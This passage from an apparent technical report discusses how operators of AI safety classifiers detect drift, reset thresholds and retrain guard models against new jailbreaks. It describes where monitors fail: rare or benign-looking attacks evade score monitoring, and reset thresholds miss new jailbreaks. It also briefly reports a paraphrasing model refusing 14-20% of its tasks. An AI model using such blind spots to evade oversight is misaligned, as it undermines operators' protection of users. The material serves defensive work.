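| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

DeBERTa's monitor was slowest on the suffixes, while Llama Guard's was fastest on them. An operator therefore could not assume that a delay measured on one classifier would apply to another.

On the paired streams of 500 prompts each, the false-alarm rate was 5.6% overall and ranged from 2.0% to 9.5% across classifiers. A service with a million messages a day would process 2,000 streams of that length, so a 5.6% rate would produce more than 100 false alarms a day. To avoid this, the service would have to monitor a small sample of its traffic or set the alarm level using much longer streams.

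### Changed scores and lost accuracy

An alarm means the scores have changed, which can happen without any loss of accuracy. Leong's reference prompts were harmless and the later ones were mostly harmful, so a perfect classifier would have set off the alarm very quickly by scoring the new prompts correctly. Leong points out that the experiment tests whether the alarm detects a constructed change in scores, not whether it detects worse decisions.

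The test software cut every text to its first 1,000 characters, which left only harmless material in 200 of the 300 long texts. The monitor still raised an alarm in every run, but for those 200 texts it was reacting to the harmless material around the missing harmful passage. The test also included refusals in place of some paraphrases, because the model that wrote the paraphrases had refused the task in 14% to 20% of the cases Leong reviewed.

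Accuracy can also fall without triggering an alarm. If a new attack gets the same scores as harmless messages, the classifier misses it and the distribution of scores stays the same.

Even an attack that gets high scores may be too rare for the monitor to detect. In Leong's main experiment, every prompt after the change was of the new kind. In a simulation with a constant mix of old and new prompts, the KS monitor detected the change in 80% of streams only when at least 20% of the traffic was new. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate with 4% new traffic, after about 930 prompts. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, replacing every old attack with a new one would change 0.01% of the traffic, so neither method is likely to detect the change.

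Score monitoring is therefore mainly useful for benign drift, and even there the KS statistic can miss a large relative rise in false positives. If the FPR triples from 0.1% to 0.3%, the share of benign scores below the threshold falls from 99.9% to 99.7%, a gap of only 0.002. Unless scores also move elsewhere, this gap is too small to trigger the alarm. A daily count of flags would reveal the change at once, so operators should track both the count and the KS statistic.

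#### Alarms on mixed traffic

Leong's main experiment used harmless prompts from a single dataset. Leong then combined 3,768 harmless prompts from five kinds of source, including code, creative writing and long conversations, and scored them with DeBERTa. The monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm level on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. Like a classifier threshold, an alarm level set on curated prompts may not fit more varied traffic.

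These alarms counted as false because nothing harmful had arrived, but the benign traffic had changed, and creative writing caused most of the difference. Before the test, Leong removed prompts that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative-writing prompts. An operator with a threshold of 0.5 would have wanted to know that such traffic was coming.

### Reweighting old examples

After an alarm, an operator may have plenty of new messages but no new labels. Weighted conformal prediction tries to adapt the old labelled examples to the new traffic. Each old example gets a weight:

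weight = how common such examples are in new traffic / how common they were in old traffic

Suppose an old benign sample has 900 chat messages and 100 programming questions, and the new traffic is split evenly between the two. Each chat message gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9, or 0.56, and each programming question a weight of 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. If 9 chat messages and 10 programming questions score above 0.6, the FPR at that threshold is 1.9% on the old traffic. The weighted estimate for the new traffic is (9 × 0.56 + 10 × 5) / 1,000, or 5.5%. The operator can raise the threshold until the weighted rate fits the budget.

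Nobody knows the true weights for real text, so Leong estimated them by training a logistic regression to tell old texts from new ones. The regression used the texts' embeddings, which are the lists of numbers the safety classifier uses to represent them. An old text gets a high weight if the regression gives it a high probability of being new. Leong limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10 to keep extreme values from dominating.

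Leong used the weights to build prediction sets, each listing every plausible label for a text. The target coverage, or share of sets that contain the correct label, was 90%. If a set contains both "harmful" and "harmless", or neither, the classifier abstains.

#### Why the weights failed

For Text-Moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, the weighting had almost no effect. The regression separated old texts from new ones perfectly, so every old text received the minimum weight of 0.1. Because the weights were all equal, using them was equivalent to using no weights.

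A common check would have missed the problem. The effective sample size measures how evenly the weight is spread:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

A low effective sample size usually means that a few examples dominate. Here it was 300 out of 300, which looks ideal, but it was that high because the weights were all equal and so corrected nothing.

The likely cause is that each embedding has between 768 and 4,096 numbers, while the regression had only a few hundred texts. With that many numbers per text, a linear rule can separate almost any two groups, even random halves of the same data. When Leong tried random halves with Text-Moderation, the regression correctly classified 94% of its training texts, but its AUROC on other texts was 0.53, close to guessing. Embedding size is not the whole explanation, because DeBERTa's embeddings are as large as Text-Moderation's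 and its weights did not collapse.

As a remedy, Leong reduced each embedding to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the texts vary most. On the public jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 numbers, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128, the weights for both models collapsed.

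These gains may be less useful than they look. A classifier that always abstains by returning both labels has perfect coverage, since one of them must be correct, and Leong did not measure how often the classifiers abstained. The method also assumes that only the mix of texts has changed, but all the old examples were harmless and all the new ones harmful. No weighting can help with traffic that resembles none of the old examples. An operator who can get fresh labels should use them instead of reweighting old ones.

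### Resetting the threshold

A reset on fresh benign traffic takes six steps:

1. **Freeze the classifier.** Fix the model version, its prompt and the way the system combines its scores. A change to any of these would make the new threshold obsolete before it is in use.
2. **Draw fresh traffic.** Take a random sample of recent messages without looking at their scores, with at most one message per user so that the examples are roughly independent. For a budget of 0.1%, a sample of about 10,000 gives a reasonably precise threshold.
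3. **Check the labels.** With 10,000 benign messages and a budget of 0.1%, the conformal threshold is the tenth-highest benign score. Reviewers can start at the top of the ranking and stop once they have found ten benign messages, because harmful messages further down barely affect the result.
4. **Recompute the threshold.** Do this separately for each harm, and check the FPR for each language or group of users that matters.
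5. **Run it without enforcement.** Let the system record what the new threshold would flag while the old one stays in force. Measure the FPR on this new traffic, test recall on stored attacks from every known family, and read the messages on which the two thresholds disagree.
6. **Deploy.** Keep the old threshold ready in case the new one causes trouble, and continue to count flags.

Attacks in the benign sample are the main hazard. If reviewers mistake five high-scoring attacks for benign messages, the tenth-highest score in the sample will be the fifth-highest benign score, and the FPR will average about 0.05%, half the budget. A large campaign does more damage. If it makes up 0.5% of traffic, the sample will contain about 50 of its messages. If nobody removes them and they outscore everything else, the new threshold will be the tenth-highest attack score, and the classifier will flag only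 nine of the 50.

Automatically deleting every high-scoring message is no solution, because the highest-scoring benign messages go too and the new threshold ends up too low.

Many operators have labels only for flagged messages, because reviewers see nothing else. Operators can use those labels to count the false alarms a higher threshold would avoid, but not to tell what a lower one would catch or how many attacks the current one misses. Estimating these also requires labels for a random sample of unflagged messages, with extra messages from just below the threshold.

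A trial without enforcement also doesn't measure how people respond to being blocked. They reword blocked messages, so the traffic may change again once the new threshold takes effect.

### How often to reset

*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) compares frozen and updated thresholds over 30 months of Android apps. The threshold applied to the classifier's uncertainty, not to how malicious an app looked. Apps above it went to human analysts, with a target of 400 a month.

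They tried three rules on 16 combinations of a classifier and an uncertainty measure. The frozen threshold came from the first half of 2022. The other two rules reset the threshold every month, using either all earlier months or only the latest six. The table gives averages over the 16 combinations, except for the typical distance from the target, which is a median. The F1 score covers only the apps that did not go to analysts:

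| Threshold | Apps sent to analysts per month | Typical distance from 400 | F1 on the remaining apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 301 | 257 | 34.1% |
| Reset on all earlier months | 329 | 205 | 33.0% |
| Reset on the latest six months | 417 | 148 | 31.5% |

The six-month rule stayed closest to the target. Referrals under the frozen threshold drifted away from the target partly because the number of new apps fell from 5,600 a month to 1,700. A fixed threshold holds the share of referrals steady at best, so fewer apps mean fewer referrals even if the scores don't change. Using all earlier months helped less because the large early months dominated the data.

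Resetting may not have made the whole system worse, despite the drop in F1. Under the six-month rule, most combinations sent more apps to analysts, including malware that the classifier had already identified correctly, and F1 does not count what analysts then find. But even with the six-month rule and retraining on 400 new labels every month, the classifiers became less accurate, with every combination's F1 on all apps falling by 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points a month.

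Operators of harm classifiers also have to choose between holding the false positive rate constant and holding the number of flags constant. If traffic doubles, a threshold with a 0.1% false positive rate produces twice as many false alarms, which may be more than the reviewers can handle. Holding the number of flags constant would keep the reviewers' workload manageable, but it would require a higher threshold, and the system would miss more attacks only because the service had grown.

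The length of the window matters too. For three months after a sudden change, at least half of a six-month window is out of date. Herzog and colleagues needed a long window because they had only a few thousand apps a month. A service with millions of messages a day could use the past week, but it would risk fitting the threshold to a holiday or news event.

### What a reset cannot restore

Suppose a classifier has a threshold of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.1%. The service then attracts security students, whose harmless questions score high, and a new jailbreak starts to spread. Of every million requests, 60 are attacks of known kinds and 40 use the new jailbreak:

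| | Threshold 0.80 | Reset to 0.92 |
|---|---|---|
| FPR | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| False alarms | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Known attacks caught, of 60 | 54 | 51 |
| New attacks caught, of 40 | 24 | 10 |
| TPR | 78% | 61% |

Resetting the threshold brings the FPR back to 0.1%, but the system now catches a quarter of the new attacks, down from 60%. Detection of known attacks hardly drops because most of them score well above both thresholds. Tracking only false alarms or testing only on stored attacks would therefore not reveal the loss.

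The reset avoids 4,000 false alarms but misses 17 more attacks. Under the cost rule, it is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 235 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who considers misses worse than that should accept a larger false-positive budget until a better classifier is ready.

### Retraining on a few examples

Catching more new attacks at the same FPR requires a better ROC curve. In *Rapid Response*, an early attempt to improve a guard model soon after a new jailbreak appears, Peng and colleagues (2024) used six jailbreak strategies and gave the defender as little as one successful example of each. A language model then wrote variations on each example, with 1,000 attempts per strategy. Peng and colleagues trained Llama Guard 2 on these variations and on benign prompts from WildChat, then reset its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged.

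With one example per strategy, the success rate of further attacks of the same kind fell by 99.6%, averaged over three chat models. For modified versions of the strategies, which the guard model had not seen, it fell by 93.6%. When retrained without the variations, the guard model let through 12% of attacks across both groups, compared with about 1.3% when retrained on the full set.

Refusals of benign prompts rose only slightly, so the guard model had become better at separating attacks from benign prompts. Peng and colleagues note that part of the improvement may be specific to the test. Llama Guard 2 had probably not been trained on WildChat before, and they measured refusals on WildChat too.

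The approach depends on someone first noticing the new jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assumed that the operator could identify successful attacks by checking responses afterwards. They also warn that a fast response, like review after the fact, may come too late when a single answer can do serious harm. A fast response works better if people try jailbreaks on minor requests before dangerous ones.

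Anthropic later took the same approach when it retrained on variations of known jailbreaks, at the cost of a higher FPR on biology questions.

#### Retraining without new labels

Piet and colleagues went further and retrained their detector every week without any new human labels. Each week's detector labelled the new prompts, and the next one trained on those labels as if they were correct. These are the TPRs at two fixed FPRs:

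| Detector | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The detector's own labels worked as well as correct ones because the jailbreaks changed slowly. Each week the detector recognised most of the new jailbreaks because they resembled earlier ones, and training on these new examples prepared it for the next week's. The small number of templates probably helped, since the same template could appear in both training and testing with different harmful requests.

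Self-labelling fails on a jailbreak unlike any before it, because the detector labels it benign and is then retrained on that wrong label. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second detector that needs no labels. It takes prompts that got a harmful answer and tests whether the same wording also gets harmful answers to ten other requests. It missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at an FPR of 1%, worse than the retrained detector, but it found some new kinds of attack that the retrained one missed. Because of its higher FPR, they suggest using it to alert analysts rather than to label training data automatically.

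Piet and colleagues compared the detectors at equal false positive rates. An operator who retrains weekly would have to reset the threshold every week to get the same results.
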